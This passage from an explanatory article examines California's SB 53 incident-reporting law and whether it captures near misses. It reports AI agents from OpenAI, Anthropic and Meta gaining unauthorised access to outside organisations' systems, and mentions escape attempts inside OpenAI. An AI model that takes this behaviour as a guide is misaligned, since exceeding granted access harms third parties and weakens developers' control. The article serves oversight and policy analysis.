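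California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a separate investigation. If he decided the deception rule applied, he could seek a penalty for failure to report. The Federal Trade Commission also began an inquiry over the summer. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations and was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards.

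These investigations can force companies to hand over far more than an incident report would contain. An SB 53 report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the event involved internal use. But investigators first have to hear about an event, and they learned of this one because the victim noticed it and both companies went public. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said AI safety would not be solved "by any single company working in secret".

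### Whether near misses reach the authorities

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. They matter for ordinary accidents because there are more of them to learn from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies have 200 failures of control a year and one in 500 injures somebody. A rule requiring reports of injuries would produce one report every two and a half years, while a rule requiring reports of all failures would produce about four a week. Near misses matter even more for extinction, because nobody could learn from the event itself.

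Anthropic's first search of its own test records missed the January intrusion by Claude Opus 4.6 but found three other cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. A contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and the organisations they entered had names very similar to those in the exercise.

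The three cases show the gap in SB 53 more clearly than OpenAI's does. Anthropic says the models did not break out or deceive the company, so even a generous reading of the deception rule would not cover these cases. One involved a model below the frontier threshold, for which the law only encourages reports. Yet all three were failures of control that affected outsiders. Meta has disclosed a similar intrusion, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local.

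Snow acknowledged that officials had learned of these events from voluntary disclosures, not from reports the law required. Cal OES has since briefed developers on their duties and begun writing procedures for responding to extreme AI incidents. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page also links to a confidential reporting portal open to both developers and the public, so a victim such as Hugging Face could use it. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

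A reasonable argument for keeping the definition narrow is that companies run so many tests that a rule covering every odd result could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. Investigating even one event is also expensive. OpenAI said its outside advisers were working through billions of agent actions, and METR's investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as one of the attackers.

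Companies may also hesitate to describe failures that could expose them to lawsuits. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by letting pilots report near misses confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for accidental violations they report promptly. California already exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it offers developers no comparable protection from penalties.

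A narrow amendment could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its developer's control, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would cover the OpenAI and Anthropic cases but leave out ordinary test failures, which could avoid most of the excess reports. It would not cover the warnings inside OpenAI in May, so legislators might extend the rule to serious escape attempts that the developer had not set out to provoke.

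Proposals so far have focused on other parts of the law. On 22 August OpenAI asked California to add monitoring of models during training and testing, and tougher cybersecurity rules, to SB 53, which the company had opposed (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). Such monitoring might have caught the agents earlier, but the state would benefit directly only if companies also had to report what they found. At the August hearing, Anthropic's representative asked whether the compute threshold was too high. Snow said Cal OES was still evaluating the law's thresholds and would work with legislators if they needed to change.

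At the end of August the legislature passed SB 813, which requires the state, by January 2028, to certify independent organisations to test frontier models. Those organisations might discover near misses that companies had overlooked or chosen not to report.

California has not yet published any incident data. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the portal had received any reports, Snow described the office's discussions with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's official listing of the annual summaries, shows no filing yet. The first summary will contain only anonymous, combined information about incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. A count of zero could mean that the year was safe or that officials did not consider that year's intrusions reportable.
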